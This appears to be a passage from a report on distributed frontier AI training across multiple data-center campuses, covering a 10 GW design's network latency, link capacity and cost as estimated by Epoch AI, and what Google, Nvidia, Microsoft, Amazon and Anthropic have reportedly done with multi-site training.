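The total of roughly 220 milliseconds meets the target. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchange, the run would take at most five days longer than on one campus. Each link would carry 30 times as much data as a major transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

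With New Mexico's chips, the same 10 GW of facility power would allow 1.1 to 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Faster chips would also leave less time between updates, so the links would need more capacity to keep the loss near 5%.

Epoch AI says the plants in this design are unlikely to be able to provide so much capacity, and uses them only to show that enough power exists across a wide area. The design assumes that engineers can already run several hundred megawatts of chips as one machine at each site. Reinforcement learning would make the network easier to build, because separate sites can generate attempts with little communication between them.

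### What developers have done across campuses

EPRI reports that Google trained its Gemini models across data centers in separate metropolitan areas, though the distances between them are unclear, and that it has reportedly built training clusters from sites 15 to 50 miles apart. In a May 2025 test, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. The model in the 10 GW design is more than 200 times as large.

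Other companies have built the hardware for larger runs. Microsoft intends to use the network between its Fairwater campuses for training across regions. Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, is spread over three states. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic was using a million Trainium2 chips there. At Epoch AI's figure of 871 watts per chip, they would draw about 0.9 GW of IT power. But the chips could be running many separate jobs, including serving customers, so the largest training run across the sites could use much less power.

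EPRI notes that Anthropic has predicted frontier runs would need 5 GW of linked clusters by 2027, but Anthropic gave no concrete plan for building them. At New Mexico's efficiency, 5 GW of IT power would allow the same 1.3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 150 days on one campus or several, minus any utilization lost to the links. Epoch AI calculated its 5% figure for a network that nobody has built.
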